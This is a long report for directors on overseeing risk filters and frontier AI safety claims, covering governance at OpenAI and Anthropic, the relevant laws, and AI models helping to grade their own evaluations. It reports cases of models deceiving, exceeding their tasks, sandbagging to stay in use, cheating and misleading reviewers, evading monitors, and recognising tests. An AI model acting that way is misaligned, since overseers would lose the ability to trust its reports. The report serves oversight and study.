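A test result is out of date once the software or the business changes. Vendors update their models, sometimes several times a year, and a filter that worked on last year's door controllers may fail on new ones. The company should test a tool before first using it, then again after any update or change of settings, when it launches a new product, and on a fixed schedule in between.

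The Federal Reserve also recommends validating models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. Planted cases work for these models because the tester only needs to put reports in and see what comes out. In large companies, a separate validation team can do the testing while internal audit checks the team's work. A smaller company could hire an outside firm or use staff from another department.

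The board should see the test result next to the number of serious incidents on page 143, in a sentence such as "The software found 44 of 50 test cases this quarter." If the result falls below the pass mark, somebody needs authority to switch the software off and have people read the reports until it works again. Julian Moore, a consultant quoted by AICD, advises companies to set escalation thresholds in advance and rehearse what they would do if a system failed.

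### What the checks cost

Writing 50 test cases at 15 minutes each would take about 12 hours, and tracing 59 statements at ten minutes each would take about ten. On those assumptions, the lift company could do both every quarter with about three working days of one person's time. That is not a good reason to skip the checks, because without them the directors would not know whether hospital lift doors open onto empty shafts.

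Most of the largest banks still can't automatically trace every figure from first entry to board paper, even though they have had more than a decade to do it and regulators have pressed them. Other companies would do better to begin with their one or two most critical risks, and to trace a sample of their data rather than map all of it.

The bigger problem may be the demand on directors' attention. They already have too little time to read their board papers, and a 12-page report on the quality of the other reports would leave them even less. They need the test result, any change in settings and the worst error the auditors found, which should take half a page.

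### Is this management's job?

AICD warns that directors who use AI to dig into operational detail blur the line between the board and management. It regards the gap between what managers and directors know as deliberate, and says non-executives who receive ever more detailed information may face greater legal risk. AICD advises directors to tell management if an AI tool reveals something the board pack should have included, rather than keep using the tool as a substitute for good papers.

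Digging through logs is best left to managers, but commissioning a test of the software is part of the board's oversight. The Basel Committee gives boards the job of deciding what information they need and objecting when they don't get it. A board can ask how many planted cases the software found without taking over managers' decisions, such as which lift to repair first.

Directors can partly define "serious" themselves. They can't grade 10,000 reports, but they can name a few events that must always reach them, whatever score the software gives. "Any door that opens without a lift behind it" is a good example, because a technician can recognise it and nobody can redefine it by changing a setting.

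The warning that testing creates legal risk is partly right in Delaware. If nobody tests the software, the directors don't know that it misses 40% of serious reports, and they can't consciously ignore what they don't know. Once they learn this from a test, they have to respond. But a response can protect them even if it fails, as Boeing's directors found, and a court could treat avoiding testing for fear of the results as evidence of bad faith. In countries where directors can be liable for carelessness alone, not testing may be the greater risk.

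### Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI model could compare every sentence of a board paper with its source and read all 9,788 closed reports, which no auditor would do. It would cost little and wouldn't get tired. But two models may make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or learned from similar text. The Federal Reserve warns banks that models relying on the same data, assumptions or methods can go wrong together.

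Suppose the first filter and the second each catch 90% of serious reports. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, and the pair misses only 1%. If they make identical mistakes, the pair still misses 10%, and the second filter makes the company more confident without catching any more serious reports.

A company can measure where it stands between those extremes. If internal audit plants 200 cases, the first filter will miss about 20. The second should then catch about 18 of the 20 if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it catches only eight, the two filters together miss 12 of the 200 cases, or 6%, and the board can decide whether that is good enough.

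The second check could be a fixed rule instead of a language model. A rule that sends a person every report containing both "door" and "shaft" would raise some false alarms, but it wouldn't depend on a language model's classification of what is routine. It would also miss the technician's report that said "opened with no car there", so the company would still need to plant that report and see what happened to it.

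## Who oversees safety claims at frontier AI developers?

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide whether a new AI model is safe enough to release. OpenAI has a committee of directors that can stop a release, but the company has not said whether the committee has ever done so. Anthropic's executives normally tell their board after approving a risk report. They need the board's approval only if their case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with the risks that other developers create.

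Both companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a release, their staff test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it deceives its users. They then make safety claims, which are statements that a model's risks are below a stated level or that its safeguards work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". A misaligned model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, so Anthropic is claiming it has probably not overlooked a model that does this severely and in most situations.

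A director would find Anthropic's claim harder to check than anything on page 143 of the lift company's board pack. A technician saw the hospital door open onto an empty shaft and wrote it down, whereas Anthropic's claim is a judgement that combines several weaker ones. One of these is only that the training process was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such a problem. The company lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged in February that ruling out dangerous levels of skill at AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

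### What OpenAI's board was not told in 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Its six board members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman. On November 17 the other four dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

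One of the three, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

According to *The Optimist*, the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, Altman told the board that a safety panel OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and that directors learned of it from an employee who stopped one of them in a corridor after a board meeting.

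Toner could check Altman's claim about the three features because he had presented it to the board, but no executive had mentioned the test in India.

Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's account. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, responded by citing the findings of WilmerHale, a law firm the new directors had hired to investigate. Its lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the old board had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

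The finding about product safety doesn't contradict Toner, though Taylor presented it as a rebuttal. Directors can have no complaint about a particular product and still conclude that they can't trust what they are told about any product.

The board's own information was poor too. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. In sworn testimony in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, he said that most of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and admitted that he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. WilmerHale found that the board acted without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

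A scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) considers the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman a failure on the directors' own terms, since he stayed and "all the board members who cared about safety are gone". The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they had told staff and investors so little that few had a reason to support them.

### How a model reaches release at OpenAI

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, staff describe a model's abilities in one report and the protections around it in another. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, estimates the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model. The leaders can reject that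 advice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns the board's Safety and Security Committee to oversee their decisions.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and information, and the board can reverse the decision. Before that year's AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns.

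OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI announced that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in late 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

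OpenAI does not appear to have published what a briefing must contain or how long before a release it must happen. Both details matter because a committee can't delay a model that is already on sale, and it can only demand more information if something in the briefing prompts it to. The executives who want to release the model also prepare the briefing.

In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary. Some of the committee's information came from that team, though its powers did not depend on it. Groups with other work to do may produce less evidence for the committee, or may be closer to the products they assess.

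### The attorneys general's conditions

To restructure in 2025, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because they supervise charities. That October its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors.

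Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. That mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. The rule applies only once someone has recognised a question as one of safety, so it might not be applied if executives described a choice between releasing a model in October or January as a matter of scheduling.

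OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit's board. It can stop the release of a new product, according to a statement by the Delaware attorney general reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The nonprofit and company boards share most of their members, so without some separation, much the same people would review a release that the company's directors favoured. Under the conditions in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, did not sit on the company's board.

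Under this arrangement, Kolter gave up a vote on the company's board but can still attend its meetings and see the safety information its directors receive, the Associated Press reported. He can therefore compare what executives tell the directors with what they tell his committee.

The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano to its board. Until 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Taylor, who chairs both boards, expects him to strengthen the committee's work. A director who has done this research is more likely to notice what a briefing leaves out.

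Critics doubt that any of this limits the company. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The scholar interviewed by Fortune argues that directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023. In a September critique, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve releases. These doubts are reasonable but hard to test, because an effective committee might also leave no public trace. Executives who expect it to object could drop a model before it votes.

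### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported the decision. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for directions.

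OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though it expected the model to be considerably better than GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*).

The decision is good evidence that bad test results can reach the people who control releases and change their minds, but it shows little about the directors' role. An OpenAI executive gave the public explanation, and the company does not appear to have said whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered the cancellation, approved it or learned of it afterwards. The outcome would look the same from outside if the committee had done nothing.

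Staff may also continue to use a model after the company cancels its release. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for customers. Not For Private Gain quotes the committee's remit as covering "model development and deployment", so the committee could ask how staff use a shelved model.

### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Anthropic assesses its models under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that covers all its released models and some that only its staff use.

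Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any plans that depend on it.

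The directors receive the report only after this, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects most of the directors. Both also receive the internal criticism, which is a strength of the system. Anthropic's policy entitles directors to read their staff's objections, whereas at Teligent two executives could agree between themselves what to tell the board about a failed inspection.

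New models often come out between reports. If one is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis. The policy doesn't require the board to approve that analysis or the release. Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company, so the directors could still stop a release, but they would have to intervene on their own initiative.

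The policy makes one exception, for marginal risk. Anthropic might conclude that AI models across the industry could help terrorists but argue that its own model adds little risk because a competitor already sells something similar. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

Whether directors vote depends on how executives describe the risk. Executives can approve the report themselves if they conclude that the risk is low, but they need the directors' permission if they conclude that it is high but that competitors are no better. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote would therefore have a reason to describe the risk as low. The best protection against this is the staff criticism that directors receive.

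In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. The board has to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so directors have more say over the rules than over any single release.

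### Routes around Anthropic's executives

Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The board receives a quarterly update on these reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. At least one director receives any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. At least 200 employees can read each Risk Report in full, which makes it more likely that someone will notice a misleading claim.

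Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand that outside experts review a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Otherwise Anthropic must commission a review only if a model could automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the report's public version. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so directors may have to vote before they see the comments. Anthropic hopes to reverse that order. It also hires an outside firm roughly once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but that firm doesn't judge whether the conclusions were right.

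On November 30, 2026, Anthropic went further than its policy required. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Amodei, its chief executive, announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Anthropic was willing, but its directors' part in the decision isn't publicly known. If the decision was Amodei's, he can presumably reverse it too.

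### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The law allows its directors to consider the public interest but makes them accountable only to shareholders, which Anthropic's founders thought was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as a reason for creating the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

The Trust elects and removes a majority of the board's "authorized members", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. This means a majority of seats, including any that are empty. In early October the Trust controlled four of the seven seats but had filled only three, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the LessWrong forum. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected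 by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking any tie. The share offering may have changed these arrangements.

Two of the shareholders' three directors were Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. Amodei therefore approves a Risk Report as chief executive and then oversees that approval as a director, under a chair who, as president, reports to him. Such overlaps are common in American companies, but they make the Trust's directors more important.

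According to Anthropic's prospectus, the seven founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he also thinks that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' powers are hard to assess because the agreement that set up the Trust is not public.

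Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure whether it benefits humanity. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when benefiting the public is expensive. The pause in releases may be the first such test since the company went public.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers rely more heavily on executives. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, serious findings go to councils of senior staff. The directors of its parent company, Alphabet, also oversee a search engine, an advertising business and much else, so AI safety is one of many subjects in their board papers. Under the framework Meta published in February 2025, senior leaders decide on releases. Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair, and controls a majority of shareholder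 votes.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, assigned named staff to particular risks in its 2025 framework. It had been a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported. None of the three appears to have anything like OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Trust. They may still make good safety decisions, but directors who wanted to know how would depend almost entirely on the executives who made them.

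### What the law requires

| Law | In force | What it requires for directors | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | They receive staff disclosures about catastrophic risk at least every quarter | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Nothing specific | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Under the code, a board committee or another independent body oversees the management of severe risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

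SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies above that revenue threshold must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out, but the statute doesn't require directors to approve a framework, a test result or a release.

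The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models or how the company manages that risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a weapon that the model helped to make. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A false statement is lawful if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Company law separately determines whether directors could be personally liable for a false claim.

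SB 53's most useful rule for directors requires large developers to give employees who assess or manage these risks an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. At OpenAI in 2022, by contrast, the board learned the news about India because an employee happened to meet a director in a corridor.

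Quarterly reports to directors may be too slow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models in September 2026 and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If an employee had raised a concern just after a quarterly report, several models could have reached the public before directors read about it. A company can pass on disclosures sooner, as Anthropic promises to do with the most serious ones.

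New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators later amended it to follow California's law closely. The act will require large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Unlike California's law, it does not require quarterly disclosures to directors.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which describes the board's role in more detail than either American law. Under the code, a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages the risks. Individual executives are responsible for particular risks, and an executive who doesn't run the core business monitors the process. Someone such as the head of internal audit then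 tells the board whether the process works.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices fit the code and California's law.

These laws grew out of the companies' own policies. Anthropic published the first safety framework, 11 other companies followed, and GovAI describes those documents as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and Europe. A developer in California can still weaken its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it withdrew its general commitment to pause. The developer must publish any significant change and the reasons for it within 30 days, and must follow its existing framework until it makes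 the change.

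## What if the model helps produce the evidence about its own safety?

Developers already use AI models to test AI models, and sometimes a model helps to test itself. The clearest example is in the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 to describe the model's tests and their results. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 "extensively" to debug the software that was evaluating Opus 4.6, analyse the results and fix problems.

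Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this kind of access to influence how its developer measured it. It argued that the risk was small with Opus 4.6 because models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. But the model had helped repair some of the tests that could have found that evidence. A LessWrong post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, criticises Anthropic for acknowledging this circularity without resolving it.

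The argument from training methods is more robust because it doesn't depend on those tests. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report bases it on experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and how hard it is to deliberately produce subtly misaligned models. The argument is weakest when a new model differs a lot from earlier ones, which is when a board most needs good evidence.

### Where AI enters the evidence

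Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model lies about a task it has failed. Staff write 200 scenarios and run the model through each one ten times, producing 2,000 transcripts of what the model wrote and did. A grader reads them and marks 40 as dishonest. An analyst works out the rate, 2%, and a colleague puts it in a report. The directors may read one sentence of that report.

An AI model can do any of these jobs, and Anthropic's models do several. For Opus 4.6, automated audits covered thousands of transcripts. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary of the company's cards, Opus 4.6 then graded answers and reviewed transcripts for the card of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge model scored it. Benzinga's *Anthropic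 Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, so people probably no longer write most of the test software.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the February card, Mowshowitz complained that the card was mostly Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no human supervision. The card does include evidence from people, such as trials with human participants, reports from staff who had used the model and tests by outside organisations. But Anthropic itself warned that teams might come to accept code changes they don't fully understand.

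Anthropic gets most of the criticism on this subject partly because it publishes the most. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, credited the company for this level of detail and said most companies wouldn't provide it. If another developer's system card has no similar passage, its directors should not take that as a sign that people, rather than the model, did the work.

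### Ordinary error

The 2% figure can be wrong even if the tested model has no tendency to interfere, because the grader may misread transcripts, and its mistakes may be concentrated in the cases that matter.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared an AI judge with a person who had labelled 105 responses without AI help. The judge gave the same label to 35 of the 38 responses in which the person thought the model had complied with a request, and to 18 of the 21 refusals, but to only five of the 27 that the person had labelled as safe help. A report that gave only the overall agreement rate of 69% would hide this problem. Only one person labelled the responses, so some of the disagreements may be that person's mistakes.

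An AI judge can agree with a human most of the time and still miss every risky response. In a small pilot described in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge agreed with a human's safety-risk labels 72% of the time but caught none of the 11 responses the human had labelled as risky, although its instructions included the expected behaviour for each item. Most responses were harmless, so a judge that called every one safe would have agreed with the human almost 80% of the time. Here, too, one person both wrote the test and labelled the responses.

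Some errors have nothing to do with grading. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Even thorough testing of the filters would not have revealed this, and the same was true at TD Bank. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August Risk Report.

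### Can AI judge safety research?

AI models are much better at improving a safety score than at judging which safety research is worth doing.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and inventing claims that a source doesn't support. Each problem had three to five public tests. An agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the small model with it, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A method scored zero overall unless it improved every test. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

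The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test the agents never saw, and most of the improvement carried over to larger models. The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because each person had one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. But being able to make 150 attempts at about $4 an hour is a large practical advantage.

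*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgement where no such score exists. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers rated them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the ratings differed by at least two points. The paper estimates that other researchers would pick the higher-rated proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

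With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 used little computing and no web search, so neither had judged the proposals carefully. More effort might raise both scores.

Safety reports contain both scores and judgments. "The model lied in 2% of our scenarios" is a score, which AI agents can help measure and reduce. "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", from Anthropic's August Risk Report, is a judgment that depends on deciding which evidence matters and what might be missing from it. Chen and colleagues list unknown failures as a limit of their method, because agents can't improve a score for a problem nobody has learned to measure.

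### Shared blind spots

A model and its grader can share blind spots, as the lift company's two filters might, and their training can make this more likely. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 partly with feedback from AI. Suppose the AI that gave the feedback did not recognise a certain kind of polite evasion as dishonest. Training would not discourage the evasion, and a similar model grading the finished product would not flag it, so the developer would get a clean result for the behaviour that training had missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted. That is one user's impression, but training on AI feedback would tend to produce this behaviour.

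Using a grader from another company helps a developer less than it might seem. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared the labels that people and AI models gave the same 90 items about astronomy research. Two leading models from different companies gave identical labels to 67 items, an agreement of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the two human annotators, a non-expert and a professional team, was 0.17. The models may have agreed more because they were right more often or because they made the same mistakes, and there was no set of correct answers to check them against. Agreement between two models is therefore poor evidence that either is correct.

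Chen and colleagues' study has the same weakness. Opus 4.8 agents proposed the methods, another copy of Opus 4.8 checked their code before each run, and Opus 4.8 made the final decision on suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. That figure is best read as a minimum because it covers only the cheating that Opus 4.8 could recognise.

### A model with a stake in the result

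Random grading errors will sometimes make a model look worse than it is. But if training has given the grading model a tendency to protect itself or similar models, its errors will mostly make the graded model look better, and averaging more grades won't correct this bias.

Researchers have found parts of this problem in tests, though not a model that falsified its developer's safety evidence to protect itself. In most of the 39 cases that Chen and colleagues confirmed, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. This finding concerns an ability that testers had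 set out to measure, and Anthropic concluded that it did not affect the decision to release the model.

The best-documented problem is that models recognise tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Meta's Muse Spark mentioned being tested more often than any other model it had examined. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong survey of the subject, the model named Apollo in its reasoning and deliberately underperformed to stay in use.

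A model's recognising a test is harmful only if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company reveals little about whether this made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much. The 43% is also a judge model's estimate.

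The effect on the invented 2% could be large. If recognizing the test shaped the model's choice in 43% of the 2,000 transcripts, it didn't in the other 1,140. If all 40 dishonest transcripts were among those 1,140, the model lied in 3.5% of them, which is probably a better guide to how often it will lie to customers. The two groups might differ in other ways, for example if the obviously artificial scenarios were also easier. A report could still give both rates with little extra work.

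Developers can also try to remove the effect. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test and then repeated its audits. The method works only to the extent that researchers can identify that activity.

A developer's own evidence is not always favorable to its model. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web.

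### Outside reviewers

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders examine its reasoning as well as its models. Its main reviewer is METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) let its internal stress-testing team and METR read the passages removed from the public version, and asked both whether the removals were justified.

In early 2026 METR reviewed two drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would deliberately sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented" and suggested further analysis in places. According to an AI-written news summary, *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, METR disagreed with Anthropic on two points. It was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested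 had weakened the evidence, and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

METR was harsher about another part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the danger of models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on asking staff, and the Opus 4.6 system card describes a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also objected that AI could speed up research by a dangerous amount long before it fully replaced anyone.

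That objection was still unresolved in November. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) used the estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. Directors who had read only Anthropic's account would not have known that the decision was disputed.

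Timing limits what a review can do. METR (2026) published its sabotage review on March 12, about five weeks after Opus 4.6 went on sale. Tests of the model itself can be quicker. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with its separate safety filters turned off, that rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in the model's own refusals, which back up the filters. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

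Reviewers also see only what a developer shows them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, addresses this by stating that, except where noted, the companies had not made METR leave out anything important to its conclusions. Boards could ask for the same statement in every outside review they receive.

None of these reviewers can stop a release. Wildeford called for independent evaluators "with real authority", including some with access to classified intelligence about biological threats. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can at least demand an outside review, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not demand one for the August report.

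### Auditors

Unlike a reviewer, who reads the report that executives wrote, an auditor can choose what to examine. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in 2023 that developers of advanced AI need an internal audit team independent of senior managers that reports directly to the board. The team would check whether the company's risk management works, and whistleblowers could report concerns to it. Schuett conceded that there was little empirical evidence for the benefits, that the team would cost money and slow the company down, and that its value would depend on the people in it.

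Anthropic's stress-testing team does part of this job by independently criticising the assessment, as it did for Opus 4.6 before executives made their decision. But the model's help is most likely to cause trouble in changes made to the test software in the final week, and reviewing a finished assessment doesn't establish who made them. An internal auditor could find out from the company's own records of code changes.

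Other proposals would bring in outside auditors. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded an institute in January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier developers. Its framework grades audits by the assurance they provide, from limited outside testing to assurance strong enough to support an international treaty. Most current reviews would be near the bottom of that scale. Outside auditors would face the old problem that the company that needs a good result usually pays for the audit. They would also face a new one, because they will probably use AI models to read the evidence too.

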